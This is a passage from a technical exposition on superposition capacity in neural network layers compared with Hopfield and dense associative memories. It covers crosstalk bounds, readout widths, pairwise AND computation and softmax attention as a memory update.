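When a layer has far fewer dimensions than features, choosing the feature directions well instead of at random gains little with this readout. In associative memories, by contrast, the best possible weights store about four times as many patterns as the covariance rule at f = 0.01.

The best weights for a memory benefit from being fitted to a fixed list of patterns, but a layer must transmit nearly every sparse combination of features that may occur. Its 5.3 million weights cannot be fitted to each of 3 × 10¹³⁵ combinations, so they can only give the features directions whose overlaps are small in general.

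A theorem known as the Welch bound limits how small they can be. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the mean squared overlap between different vectors is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

compared with 1/m for random directions. For 10,000 features in 530 dimensions, the best arrangement lowers the crosstalk variance by only 5 per cent. When Guo, Liu and Gore forced all directions to have the same length, training reached this bound at every setting they tested. It also changed the shape of the crosstalk distribution, making large positive values rarer, which reduced the number of false outputs. This second gain disappears as m becomes small compared with n.

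It matters much more whether the readout must succeed for all combinations of active features or only nearly all. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses input values of 0 or 1 and defines success as an output that is nonzero for exactly the active features. If each feature is active at random and the directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, the readout succeeds with high probability as long as k is well below m/ln n. Success for every possible combination requires k to stay below a number proportional to √m.

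The difference comes from the signs of the overlaps, each of which is about 1/√m in size. In a typical combination, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, and the crosstalk is about √(k/m). In the worst combination, all k overlaps on some feature have the same sign, and the crosstalk is about k/√m. Making the layer a hundred times wider therefore allows almost a hundred times as many active features in typical inputs, but only ten times as many if the layer must handle every combination.

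Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the exact limit for the most regular codes, in which all overlaps have the same size. If such a code existed for 10,000 features in 530 dimensions, it would handle every combination of up to 12 active features. Handling every combination of 50 would take about 4,950 dimensions, or about two features per dimension. By the normal approximation, 2,820 dimensions are enough to handle 90 per cent of inputs, even with random directions.

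A Gardner volume for feature codes would be the fraction of all matrices W that, with suitable biases, read nearly every combination of k active features correctly. No one appears to have published this calculation. For the autoencoder's readout, the Welch bound sets the minimum crosstalk variance, so the calculation could only reveal gains from the shape of the crosstalk distribution. It could reveal more for readouts that compare several features before deciding which are active, because crosstalk does not limit them in the same way.

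## How the readout changes the count

The widths calculated for 10,000 features apply to a layer that compares each feature's reading with a threshold. Other readouts of the same features need far fewer or far more dimensions.

### Two features in one dimension

In the earlier example, where two on-off features point in opposite directions in one dimension, a ReLU readout fails only when both are active. The unexplained share of the variance is therefore p/(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as the features become sparser.

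A linear readout predicts feature 1 as a constant plus a multiple of the activation, h = x₁ − x₂. The variance of x₁ and its covariance with h are both p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p). The best multiple is therefore ½, and the prediction explains half of the variance of feature 1 at every p. The same holds for feature 2, with a multiple of −½. Using the dimension for feature 1 alone would explain all of that feature's variance and none of feature 2's, which is the same total, so superposition doesn't improve a linear readout here.

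The general limit, from Shi and colleagues, is that a linear readout of m dimensions explains at most m/n of the total variance of n uncorrelated features with equal variance. For 10,000 features in 530 dimensions, the limit is 5.3 per cent, however sparse the features are.

The same readout can do well by one criterion and badly by another. An error of 0.1 hardly matters for deciding whether a feature is 0 or 1. But if each feature is active with probability p = 0.005, its standard deviation is only 0.07, so a readout with a typical error of 0.1 on every feature explains less variance than one that always predicts the mean. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) separates reconstructing the features' values from identifying which features are active. When features outnumber dimensions, no linear readout can reconstruct all the values exactly, but a threshold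 on its readings can sometimes identify the active features without error.

They also show that the Welch bound on crosstalk holds when the layer represents a feature along one direction and reads it along another, provided the readout responds to that feature with strength 1.

### Every combination or nearly every combination

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read all n features to within an error ε. The map must work for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order k² ln n is enough and a width of order (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) is necessary, with constants that depend on ε.

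In the worst case, up to k overlaps all push a reading in the same direction. If each overlap is below ε/k, their sum stays below ε. The largest overlap among n random directions is proportional to √(ln n/m), so a width m proportional to k² ln n/ε² is sufficient. With k fixed, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width.

The lower bound on width is harder to prove because readout directions and feature directions may differ. Garg and colleagues arrange the overlaps between them in an n × n table, whose rank is at most m. The diagonal entries, which are the overlaps between each readout and its own feature, must be close to 1. Noga Alon proved that the off-diagonal entries of such a table can all be small only if its rank is large. In a layer that is too narrow, every group of about n/(4k) features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's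 theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some feature suffers interference from at least 2k others. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates those k features causes an error of more than ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not remove this limit. An increasing activation function preserves the order of the readings, so if a threshold works after the function is applied, some threshold also works before it. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for a threshold readout of on-off features. In the one-dimensional example, the ReLU does well because the two features are rarely active together, but a guarantee for every input must also cover the inputs where they are.

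For typical inputs, the required width m is proportional to k even with a linear readout, if every feature's error must stay below a fixed bound. The crosstalk on each feature has a standard deviation of only √(k/m), and the largest crosstalk among n features is about √(2 ln n) times that. Keeping every error below ½ therefore takes about 8k ln n dimensions.

For a threshold readout of random directions, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, derive the width at which error-free recovery becomes likely:

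m = k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))².

The first square root comes from the active feature with the lowest reading, and the second from the inactive feature with the highest. The two disturbances together must fit within the gap of 1 between active and inactive readings. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives about 2,510 dimensions, close to the 2,820 needed for 90 per cent of inputs to be free of errors under the normal approximation.

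Random directions would need far more than the 4,950 dimensions calculated for the most regular code to handle every combination of 50 features. The 50 largest of 10,000 overlaps average 2.9 standard deviations, so the worst crosstalk on a typical feature in m dimensions is about 145/√m. Keeping it below ½ requires more than 80,000 dimensions, although 10,000 would be enough to give each feature its own dimension.

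### Reading all the features together

Linear and threshold readouts treat each feature separately. Sparse optimization instead finds all the feature values together, as the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation.

The three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show the difference. If features 1 and 2 have value 1 and feature 3 has value 0, the threshold readout reports ½ for each of the first two. The lists of values that produce the same activation are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for any t, because equal amounts of all three features cancel. If values cannot be negative, the sum is smallest at t = 0, so the optimization returns the correct values. It still fails if all three features have value 1, as any readout must, because the activation is then zero, the same as when no feature is active.

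Sparse optimization can recover every combination of k features exactly with a width of order k ln(n/k), provided the feature directions are suitable, as randomly chosen ones are. Like the threshold readout, it is nonlinear, but it avoids the factor k² even in the worst case. The table compares the readouts.

| Readout | Inputs | Width | k = 50, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or threshold | Every combination | From (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) to k² ln n, without constants | 3,400 to 23,000 |
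| Linear, all errors below ½ | Nearly all | 8k ln n | 3,700 |
| Threshold | Nearly all | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))² | 2,510 |
| Sparse optimization | Every combination | k ln(n/k), without constant | 265 |
| Sparse optimization, no negative values | Nearly all | 2k ln(n/k) | 530 |

The figures without constants show only how the widths scale, so the figure of 265 does not mean that covering every combination is easier than covering nearly all. Garg and colleagues also have in mind a k of order ln n, which is about 9 here, and their error condition for the linear lower bound fails at k = 50.

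The formula 2k ln(n/k) is the sparse limit of a more exact result by David Donoho and Jared Tanner. For non-negative values, their threshold for typical inputs has the form

m/n = p(1 + b²) + (1 − p)·c(−b),

with b chosen to make the right-hand side as small as possible and c the function from Gardner's calculation. Gardner's equation for sparse patterns differs only in having c(b) in place of 1 + b², and at p = 0.01 the two terms differ by less than half a per cent. Both equations then give 19, as patterns per neuron in one case and features per dimension in the other. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the threshold lies at about 310 dimensions, or 33 features per dimension.

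Sparse optimization therefore corresponds to the best possible weights in a memory, and the threshold readout corresponds to the Hebbian rule. The two readouts have the same leading term in the sparse limit, as do the two choices of weights, but the members of each pair differ widely at realistic sparsity. The comparison assumes that every feature direction is available to the readout and that the activation contains no noise.

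### Computing every pairwise AND

A layer must also supply the next layer with new features, such as "in French and about cooking". Li and colleagues calculate the width needed to compute the AND of every pair of features in a single threshold step. They use random directions and choose the k active features at random. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 outputs adds the readings of its two features. Without crosstalk, this sum equals the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), so a natural threshold is 1.5.

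The required width depends on the threshold and the error criterion. The table gives the widths for very sparse inputs, where ln k is much smaller than ln n.

| Criterion | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors tends to zero | 16k ln n | 4k ln n |
| Probability of any error tends to zero | 8k ln n | 2k ln n |

At a threshold of 1.5, most errors come from pairs with one active feature. There are about kn of them, and crosstalk on each sum has a variance of 2k/m. The expected number of errors is therefore roughly kn·e^(−m/(16k)), which falls below 1 when m exceeds 16k ln(kn).

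That calculation treats each pair's crosstalk as separate, but the pairs share readings. The pair most likely to cause an error combines the highest reading among the k active features with the highest among the inactive ones. If ln k is much smaller than ln n, the active feature contributes little to this extreme. The sum then goes wrong only if one inactive reading is off by about ½, which gives 8k ln n.

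Rare inputs cause the gap between the criteria. If one active feature has an unusually high reading, every pair that contains it moves closer to the threshold, and a huge number of outputs can fail at once. Such inputs hardly change the probability of an error but account for most of the average number of errors. In one set of simulations with 1,024 of 1,024⁶⁴ features active, none of 4,096 random trials had an error, yet the expected number of errors was about 3 × 10¹⁹. Li and colleagues could simulate so many features because they only had to sample the most extreme readings.

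The factor of two that McEliece and his colleagues found for Hopfield's network arises because their stricter criterion covers more neurons. For the ANDs, both criteria cover the same outputs, and the factor comes instead from errors that occur together.

Raising the threshold above 1.5 reduces the number of dimensions needed because inactive features outnumber active ones and so produce larger extremes. In simulations with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, an adjusted threshold gave no errors in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, while a threshold of 1.5 at the same width gave no errors in 2.

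The constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 do not apply when 50 of 10,000 features are active, because ln k is then more than 40 per cent of ln n. The full formulas give widths of 10,500, 10,000, 8,200 and 8,000, so the choice of criterion hardly matters and the layer has almost no room for superposition. A finite-size correction lowers the two figures for the probability criterion to about 6,700 and 4,900.

Storing the results takes even more space. With 50 active features, 1,225 of the 50 million pairs are active. A layer that holds all 50 million pairs as features needs 26,000 dimensions even by the sparse-limit formula for a threshold readout.

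### What the weights have to specify

A network usually needs only selected combinations, so its weights must encode which ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use this to derive an upper limit on the number of features a network can compute. They consider an architecture that can compute any ordered list of n ANDs, depending on its weights. The same n pairs can appear in n! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(n!) bits, or about 118,000 bits for 10,000 outputs. The argument does not depend on the activation function, and a more careful version allows errors on some inputs.

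If the network has a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, m² must grow at least as fast as n ln n, so the number of computed features, n, is at most of order m²/ln m. The number of stored features, by contrast, can grow exponentially with m when k is fixed.

The number of active features determines whether storage or computation sets the lower limit. A 530 × 530 matrix with one bit per weight can specify an ordered list of about 22,000 outputs. At this width, the sparse-limit formula allows 10,000 stored features when 50 are active, so crosstalk is the tighter constraint. When five are active, the formula allows more than 10²³, so the weights are the tighter constraint.

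The bound applies to architectures that must be able to carry out any task in the family, and a particular task can need fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that approximately computes all pairwise ANDs of n features with about n^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The layer has far more outputs than the square of its number of neurons. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's result, because a network that always computes every pair does not need to store which pairs to compute.

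Retrieving patterns has a similar information limit. The capacity of the Willshaw network is proportional to (N/ln N)², which differs from m²/ln m only by a logarithmic factor, because both measure how many short descriptions fit into a square matrix of weights. The descriptions stored in the Willshaw network are the patterns to be recalled, while those stored in a neural network layer are rules that apply to any sparse combination of features.

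Whether a trained network uses this capacity depends partly on the error measure in its loss. Shi and colleagues review experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained networks with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features. When the loss was the squared error, the networks computed half of the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, they spread the error over all the features, and each feature used five to seven neurons. Borobia and colleagues found that the loss had a similar effect on a worst-case measure of linear readability. In their widest networks, with 400 neurons, the limit was about 10 active features after training with the fourth power, but only 1 with the squared error.

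### One pass or repeated updates

A Hopfield network can correct errors over several updates, whereas a layer's threshold readout acts only once. Sparse optimization gets much of its advantage from repetition. One method estimates the active features, subtracts their directions from the activation, and uses the remainder to improve the estimate. Crosstalk decreases as the estimate improves.

Repeating the readout is less risky here than in a Hopfield network, because the original activation stays available at every step and the readout can compare each estimate with it. A Hopfield network replaces the cue with its own output, so errors can feed back into later steps.

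Deep networks need to correct small errors, which would otherwise grow from layer to layer. One way is to identify every feature with a threshold before computing the ANDs. By Li and colleagues' formulas, this takes 2,510 dimensions for 50 active features out of 10,000, compared with about 8,000 for computing the ANDs directly. However, holding the recovered features separately would take 10,000 neurons, one for each feature, which superposition is supposed to avoid.

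Hänni and colleagues keep the features compressed and insert correction layers between the computing layers. A network of width m can then imitate a logical circuit of width about m^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the circuit has many layers. According to Shi and colleagues, the argument is a proof sketch that covers all but a negligible fraction of inputs, and the construction requires a width of about n^(2/3)·k² for a circuit of width n. For k = 50 and n = 10,000, that is more than a million neurons. Even ignoring logarithmic factors, the construction saves neurons only when n exceeds k⁶, which is about 16 billion for k = 50.

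Adler and Shavit's construction computes n selected ANDs exactly, using about √n·ln n neurons when at most two inputs are active. These networks can be chained without accumulating errors. If up to k inputs can be active, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about k·2^k·ln n, so this construction is also impractical at k = 50.

These corrections use less prior knowledge than an associative memory does. They rely on each feature being either 0 or 1, so they can round a reading of 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 0. If an error has pushed an active feature's reading close to 0, rounding removes the feature, whereas an associative memory could restore a missing neuron from the rest of the pattern.

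## Memories with higher-order energies

Hopfield's network can restore a missing neuron from the rest of a pattern, but it holds only about 0.138 patterns per neuron. Its energy is, up to a constant, minus the sum of the squared overlaps between the network's state and the stored patterns. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a general function F:

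E = −Σ_μ F(u(μ)), where u(μ) = Σᵢ ξᵢ(μ)xᵢ.

The overlap u(μ) is N if the state matches pattern μ exactly, and typically about √N in magnitude if the two are unrelated. During recall, each neuron in turn takes whichever of its two values gives the lower energy. Networks in which F grows faster than the square of the overlap are called dense associative memories. The patterns here again have half of their neurons active, but "dense" does not refer to this coding level.

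A network of three neurons shows the benefit of a faster-growing F. Suppose it stores the four patterns in which the product of the three activities is −1. With F(u) = u², all eight possible states have an energy of −12, so energy does not distinguish the stored patterns from the other states. With F(u) = u³, the stored patterns have an energy of −24, and the other four states, which are the stored patterns with every sign reversed, have an energy of +24. The network can then fill in the third activity from any two.

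### Why a higher power stores more patterns

If F(u) = u³, multiplying out the cube gives a sum over triples of neurons. Each triple has a coupling

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σ_μ ξᵢ(μ) ξⱼ(μ) ξₖ(μ),

which generalises the Hebbian rule from two neurons to three. With F(u) = u^r, each coupling joins r neurons, and r is called the interaction order. Several physicists and engineers studied such couplings in the 1980s, among them Elizabeth Gardner in 1987.

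The signal and crosstalk calculation needs only a small change. In a large network, choosing the lower energy amounts to taking the sign of

hᵢ = Σ_μ ξᵢ(μ) · u(μ)^(r−1),

where neuron i is left out of the overlap. When the network is in pattern 1, that pattern has an overlap of about N and contributes a signal of N^(r−1). Each of the other patterns has an overlap of about √N, so it contributes a random sign times about N^((r−1)/2). P such terms add up to a crosstalk of about √P · N^((r−1)/2). The ratio of signal to crosstalk is therefore about √(N^(r−1)/P), and the network can hold a number of patterns proportional to N^(r−1). Each increase in r by one reduces another pattern's crosstalk by a factor of √N relative to the signal, which makes room for N times as many patterns.

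Krotov and colleagues calculate the crosstalk variance exactly as (2r − 3)!! · P · N^(r−1). The double factorial is the product of the odd numbers up to 2r − 3, so it is 1 for r = 2, 3 for r = 3 and 15 for r = 4. For a given pattern to be free of errors, the limit is

P = N^(r−1) / (2(2r − 3)!! ln N).

With r = 2, this limit is the N/(2 ln N) of Hopfield's network. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017) proved in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* that a closely related network can store this many patterns. If all patterns must be free of errors at once, the limit is divided by r, as can be shown by the same reasoning as for Hopfield's network, because ln(NP) is then about r ln N.

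For 100 neurons, the formula gives a capacity of 11 patterns at r = 2, about 360 at r = 3 and 7,240 at r = 4. Krotov and Hopfield stored 2,000 patterns in a network of this size and started it from 10,000 random states. The network failed to reconstruct the patterns with r = 2 and r = 3. With r = 4, most runs ended exactly in one of the stored patterns, and with r = 5 or more, all runs did.

### What the extra patterns cost

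Some of the crosstalk at r = 3 is avoidable. The square of an overlap averages N for any pattern, so each pattern pushes neuron i towards the value it has in that pattern, whatever state the network is in. The push comes from couplings in which the same neuron appears twice. Leaving those couplings out reduces the crosstalk variance from 3PN² to 2PN². At order r, the constant (2r − 3)!! becomes (r − 1)!, and the limit for a given pattern rises to

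P = N^(r−1) / (2(r − 1)! ln N).

Each neuron takes part in N^(r−1)/(r − 1)! different couplings. The network therefore stores one pattern for every 2 ln N couplings at each neuron, whatever the order. Higher-order networks store more patterns only because they have more couplings. The table gives the figures for 1,000 neurons, counting each coupling once.

| Interaction order r | Patterns | Couplings | Bits per coupling |
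|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 500,000 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 36,200 | 166 million | 0.22 |
| 4 | 12 million | 41 billion | 0.29 |

The bits per coupling rise with r because r neurons share each coupling. The earlier figure of 0.14 bits for Hopfield's network at a load of 0.138 counts each connection twice, once for each neuron it joins. If each coupling is likewise counted once for each of its r neurons, all three orders store 0.07 bits per coupling. This is half the earlier figure because recall must now be free of errors.

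Higher-order couplings also take more memory to record. At r = 3, each coupling is a sum of 36,200 terms of +1 or −1 and takes about nine bits, compared with four at r = 2. The network with r = 3 stores less per bit of memory than Hopfield's network.

Storing the patterns themselves takes less memory, since the energy depends only on their overlaps with the state. For r = 3 this takes 36 million one-bit values instead of 166 million couplings. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020) describes how a network with ordinary pairwise connections can do this by adding a layer of hidden neurons, in the simplest case one for each pattern. The connections to hidden neuron μ contain pattern μ, so that neuron computes the pattern's overlap with the state, applies a nonlinear function and sends the result back. As *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory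 networks* (2025) points out, the patterns appear in the connections in both directions. Eliminating the hidden neurons from the equations brings back the couplings between many neurons.

In this form, each new pattern requires another hidden neuron and N more stored values, unless patterns share hidden neurons, as in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026). With one hidden neuron per pattern, capacity is therefore the number of patterns the network can distinguish, whereas in Hopfield's network it is the number that fit into a fixed set of connections.

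### Exponential energies

Demircigil and colleagues replaced the power with an exponential, F(u) = e^u, which grows faster than any power. If one neuron in a stored pattern changes sign, the overlap falls by 2 and the pattern's contribution to the energy shrinks by a factor of e², or about 7.4. They proved that e^(aN) random patterns are all stable, with probability tending to 1 as N grows, for any a below (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. At that bound, e^(aN) equals 2^(N/2), the square root of the number of possible states.

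The birthday problem suggests the square root. Among 2^(N/2) random patterns there are about 2^(N−1) pairs, and each pair is identical with probability 2^(−N). Near 2^(N/2) patterns, some pairs differ in only one neuron. The two patterns in such a pair have the same energy apart from crosstalk, so the network cannot reliably keep that neuron at the right value.

Correcting errors requires more distance between patterns. If a fraction ρ of the neurons in a cue have the wrong sign, the condition becomes a < I(1 − 2ρ)/2, where

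I(x) = ½[(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)].

The table applies this formula, which is exact only in the limit of large networks, to 100 neurons that each update once.

| Wrong neurons in the cue | Limit on a | Patterns at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.347 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 per cent | 0.184 | 98 million |
| 25 per cent | 0.065 | 690 |

The capacity grows exponentially with N even when a quarter of each cue is wrong, but so does the storage needed. Listing 98 million patterns of 100 neurons takes 9.8 billion bits, while Hopfield's network has about 5,000 connections at this size.

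Lucibello and Mézard analysed the version for continuous activities, with the energy

E = −(1/β) ln Σ_μ e^(β·u(μ)) + ½|x|².

The parameter β sets how sharply the energy distinguishes the overlaps. The logarithm of a sum of large exponentials is close to the largest exponent, so crosstalk hardly matters until it exceeds the signal. Below capacity, the energy has a minimum at the stored pattern, and above capacity that minimum disappears. In Hopfield's network, by contrast, small recall errors accumulate as the load rises.

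The difference between recalling one pattern and recalling all of them is much larger here than in Hopfield's network, where it is at most a factor of two. For patterns with independent, normally distributed entries, a typical pattern can be recalled at loads up to e^(N/2). Lucibello and Mézard could guarantee recall of all patterns only up to 2^(N/4), and their simulations suggest that the true limit is close to this. For N = 100, these loads are 5 × 10²¹ and 34 million patterns. The gap arises because the patterns differ in length. A pattern's overlap with itself is its squared length, and among exponentially many patterns, a few are so short that they overlap more with a longer pattern in a similar direction than with themselves.

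If all patterns have the same length, the two limits coincide. The exponent a then rises without bound as β increases, roughly as ½ ln β, although the region from which the network can recover each pattern becomes very small. Petrova, Polyachenko and State (2026), in *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Dense Associative Memory*, instead give a maximum of a = ½. They estimate that the largest accidental overlap among e^(aN) random patterns, as a fraction of a perfect match, is √(2a), which reaches 1 at a = ½. This estimate assumes that overlaps are normally distributed, which fails when they are close to 1. The exact geometry of the sphere gives √(1 − e^(−2a)), which is 0.80 at a = ½ and always stays below 1, supporting Lucibello and Mézard.

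Far below capacity, a network can recall a pattern from a very poor cue. With N = 1,000 neurons and P = 1,000,000 patterns, the largest accidental overlap is about √(2 ln P/N), or 0.17. Lucibello and Mézard show that in a large network, a random cue can recall a pattern if their overlap exceeds this value.

### Sparse patterns at higher order

Sparse patterns and higher-order couplings raise capacity in different ways, and Löwe and Vermet combined them. In their networks, each neuron is active in a pattern with probability ln N/N, so a pattern has about ln N active neurons. Every group of r neurons has a coupling, which either counts the patterns in which all r are active or, as in the Willshaw network, switches on after the first. A neuron becomes active if its total input exceeds a threshold proportional to (ln N)^(r−1). For any fixed r, they proved that such a network can store a number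 of patterns proportional to

N^r / (ln N)^r.

The scale follows from the same counting as for the Willshaw network. The chance that r given neurons are all active in a random pattern is (ln N/N)^r, so storing a number of patterns proportional to (N/ln N)^r uses a fixed share of the couplings. For 1,000 neurons, (N/ln N)^r is about 21,000 at r = 2 and 3 million at r = 3. These numbers appear in the theorems multiplied by an unspecified positive constant, so the comparison with the 36,200 dense patterns at r = 3 is only rough.

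The gain in stored information is again smaller than the gain in the number of patterns. Each pattern carries about ln N · log₂ N bits, so the total information divided by N^r is proportional to 1/(ln N)^(r−2). As the network grows, this ratio stays constant for r = 2 but falls as 1/ln N for r = 3, as it does for dense patterns that must be free of errors.

Löwe and Vermet also let the order grow with the size of the network, setting r = κ ln N with κ between 0 and 1. To leading order in the exponent, the number of stored patterns is then the number of possible patterns with ln N active neurons, raised to the power κ. This number grows more slowly than exponentially in N, but there are also far fewer sparse patterns than dense ones. With κ = ½, the network stores roughly the square root of the number of possible patterns, much like Demircigil and colleagues' network.

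The gain depends on how the neurons are arranged. In a block network with one active neuron in each block of c neurons, the capacity is proportional to c^r. Löwe and Vermet study many small blocks, with c close to the logarithm of the number of blocks. For 200 blocks of five neurons (1,000 neurons in all), c^r is only 125 when r = 3.

All these theorems concern a single given pattern and one simultaneous update of all neurons. Löwe and Vermet do not claim that all patterns are stable at once, and they do not address how large an error the network can correct. Patterns drawn this way cannot all be stable in a large network. At N = 1,000, about 0.7 per cent of them have exactly one active neuron, which switches off because it can receive input only when r − 1 others are active. A memory with tens of thousands of patterns would contain many such patterns. Giving every pattern the same number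 of active neurons would avoid this particular failure.

### The softmax update and the autoencoder

Neural networks use the continuous version of the exponential memory in a slightly different form. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, derived the update

s′ = X · softmax(βXᵀs),

where s is the state and the columns of X are the stored patterns. The softmax function turns the overlaps into positive weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^(β·overlap). The new state is the weighted average of the patterns. If one overlap is clearly the largest, its pattern gets nearly all the weight and a single update is usually enough.

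Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of patterns such a memory can store grows exponentially with the dimension. In their two example settings, the formula guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75. With the second setting's parameters, it guarantees about 10³⁰ patterns in 1,000 dimensions.

The update is the same calculation as attention in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The state corresponds to the query, a vector used to find relevant positions in the text, and the patterns correspond to vectors computed from the text. The patterns are therefore activations, not weights, and their number grows with the length of the text.

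We can compare this update with the superposition autoencoder by letting the columns of W be the patterns in the memory and the feature directions in the autoencoder. Both networks then have m values in the narrow layer and n in the wide one.

| | Softmax memory | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Start | State s, m values | Features x, n values |
| First step | a = softmax(βWᵀs), n values | h = Wx, m values |
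| Second step | s′ = Wa, m values | y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), n values |

The memory and the autoencoder both alternate between a narrow layer and a wide one, but the memory starts with the narrow layer and the autoencoder with the wide one. If each network's output became its next input, the two would carry out the same sequence of steps, except for the nonlinear function in the wide layer.

Krotov and Hopfield showed that one update of a dense associative memory is equivalent to an ordinary network with one hidden layer, whose activation function is the derivative of F. A ReLU without a bias corresponds to r = 2 with negative overlaps set to zero. Removing the negative overlaps halves the crosstalk variance and at most doubles the capacity, so the number of patterns the memory can store remains roughly proportional to N.

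Adding a bias changes this. Petrova and colleagues study an energy in which a pattern contributes more than a tiny constant only if its overlap exceeds a fraction θ of a perfect match. With fewer than e^(θ²N/2) random patterns, no accidental overlap reaches this cutoff, so crosstalk disappears. The network can therefore reach exponential capacity without an exponential function, by ignoring all overlaps below a fixed fraction of a perfect match.

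The cutoff also protects recall against noise. In their analysis, strong enough random fluctuations destroy recall with the softmax-type energy at any load. With the cutoff, recall survives fluctuations of any strength as long as the load stays below this threshold. But the cutoff also prevents the network from using a cue whose overlap with the pattern is below θ.

### How many features fit when few are active

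The bias in the autoencoder's readout acts as the same kind of cutoff, so a layer can also hold exponentially many features if few enough are active. With random directions and k active features of value 1, the crosstalk on an inactive feature exceeds a threshold θ with probability of about e^(−θ²m/(2k)), as before. The expected number of false activations among n features stays below 1 if

n < e^(θ²m/(2k)).

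If k stays fixed while the layer becomes wider, the threshold can again move up towards 1, and the limit is

n ≈ e^(m/(2k)).

With one active feature, this is e^(m/2), the number of normally distributed patterns at which Lucibello and Mézard's memory stops recalling a typical pattern. Each additional active feature reduces the exponent. The table shows the effect in a layer of 530 dimensions, for a threshold close to 1 and for a safer threshold of ½.

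| Active features k | Threshold near 1 | Threshold ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹¹⁵ | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁵⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 10²³ | 570,000 |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 750 |
| 20 | 570,000 | 27 |
| 50 | 200 | 4 |

With 20 active features and a threshold of ½, random directions in 530 dimensions hold only 27 features, whereas 530 features would fit if each had its own dimension. The earlier result that 530 dimensions hold 10,000 features with 50 active is compatible with the last row because it allows as many false activations as there are active features, which multiplies the limit by k = 50, from 200 to 10,000.

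With this factor, n = k·e^(m/(2k)) is the sparse formula rearranged. If features are added at a constant activation probability p, the number active at once, k = pn, grows with n, and solving for n/m again gives 1/(2p ln(1/p)). The number of features grows exponentially with the width only if k does not grow as features are added.

Identifying one feature out of e^(m/2) takes m/(2 ln 2) bits, or about 0.72 bits per dimension, the same as the sparse formula gives for many active features. The activation therefore carries no more information, even though the number of possible features is exponential in m. In 530 dimensions, the 382 available bits can identify either one feature from a list of e^265 or 50 features from a list of 10,000.

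A two-dimensional example, with 120 features spaced three degrees apart around a circle, shows why features are much harder to identify when more than one is active. If only one is active, its reading is 1 and its neighbours' readings are 0.9986, so a readout without noise can identify it by choosing the largest. If two features at right angles are both active with value 1, their sum points halfway between them, and the largest reading is 1.41, for an inactive feature in that direction.

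### Selecting one item or carrying many

These parallels suggest that superposition may be a form of modern Hopfield network. Both compare a vector with many nearly orthogonal directions and use a nonlinear function to suppress accidental overlaps. Both can distinguish exponentially many items when one is present, and both need another row of weights for each new item. If so, a language model's layers could hold huge numbers of features for the same reason that attention can find one vector among many.

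The comparison holds for a single active feature but fails for several, because softmax weights must add up to 1. With 10,000 features, and ignoring crosstalk, β must be about 14 to keep the combined weight of the inactive features below 1 per cent. If two features are then active with values 1 and 0.8, the first gets about 94 per cent of the weight and the second 6 per cent. A second update removes the weaker feature almost entirely. A ReLU readout with a bias of −0.3 keeps both features, returning 0.7 and 0.5, and preserves the difference between their values.

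When two features are active with equal value, the first update keeps both but halves their strength. In the second update, each has an overlap of only ½, so more than four fifths of the weight goes to the inactive features. The state then drifts towards the average of all 10,000 directions.

Softmax memories have stable states that average several patterns, but according to Ramsauer and colleagues, these form around patterns that are similar to one another and well separated from the rest. Features in superposition have nearly orthogonal directions, so they do not meet this condition. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) treats such averages as a defect and replaces softmax with functions that can give a pattern a weight of exactly zero. The network can then recall a single pattern exactly and still has exponential capacity. This makes it better at selecting one item, but a layer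 with many active features needs to represent them all at once.

Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits and observed the change from carrying many items to selecting one as r increased. With r = 2 or 3, most hidden units responded to parts of images and supported three to five different digits. With r = 30, most resembled whole digits or large portions of them, and more than 40 per cent supported only one digit. For over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images at r = 30, no other unit contributed 90 per cent as much as the strongest. The ReLU corresponds to r = 2, where several units, each representing a part shared by different digits, jointly determine the answer.

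## Hopfield networks whose patterns are mixtures of features

The figure of 0.138 patterns per neuron applies to independent patterns, but most data consist of examples that share features. Photographs of different streets all contain windows, and French sentences about different subjects use many of the same words. Such examples overlap more than random patterns do, so a Hopfield network can recall fewer of them. But if the network stores enough of them, it begins to recall the shared features, even though none of the stored examples was a single feature. It can then also recall new combinations of those features.

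### Building examples from features

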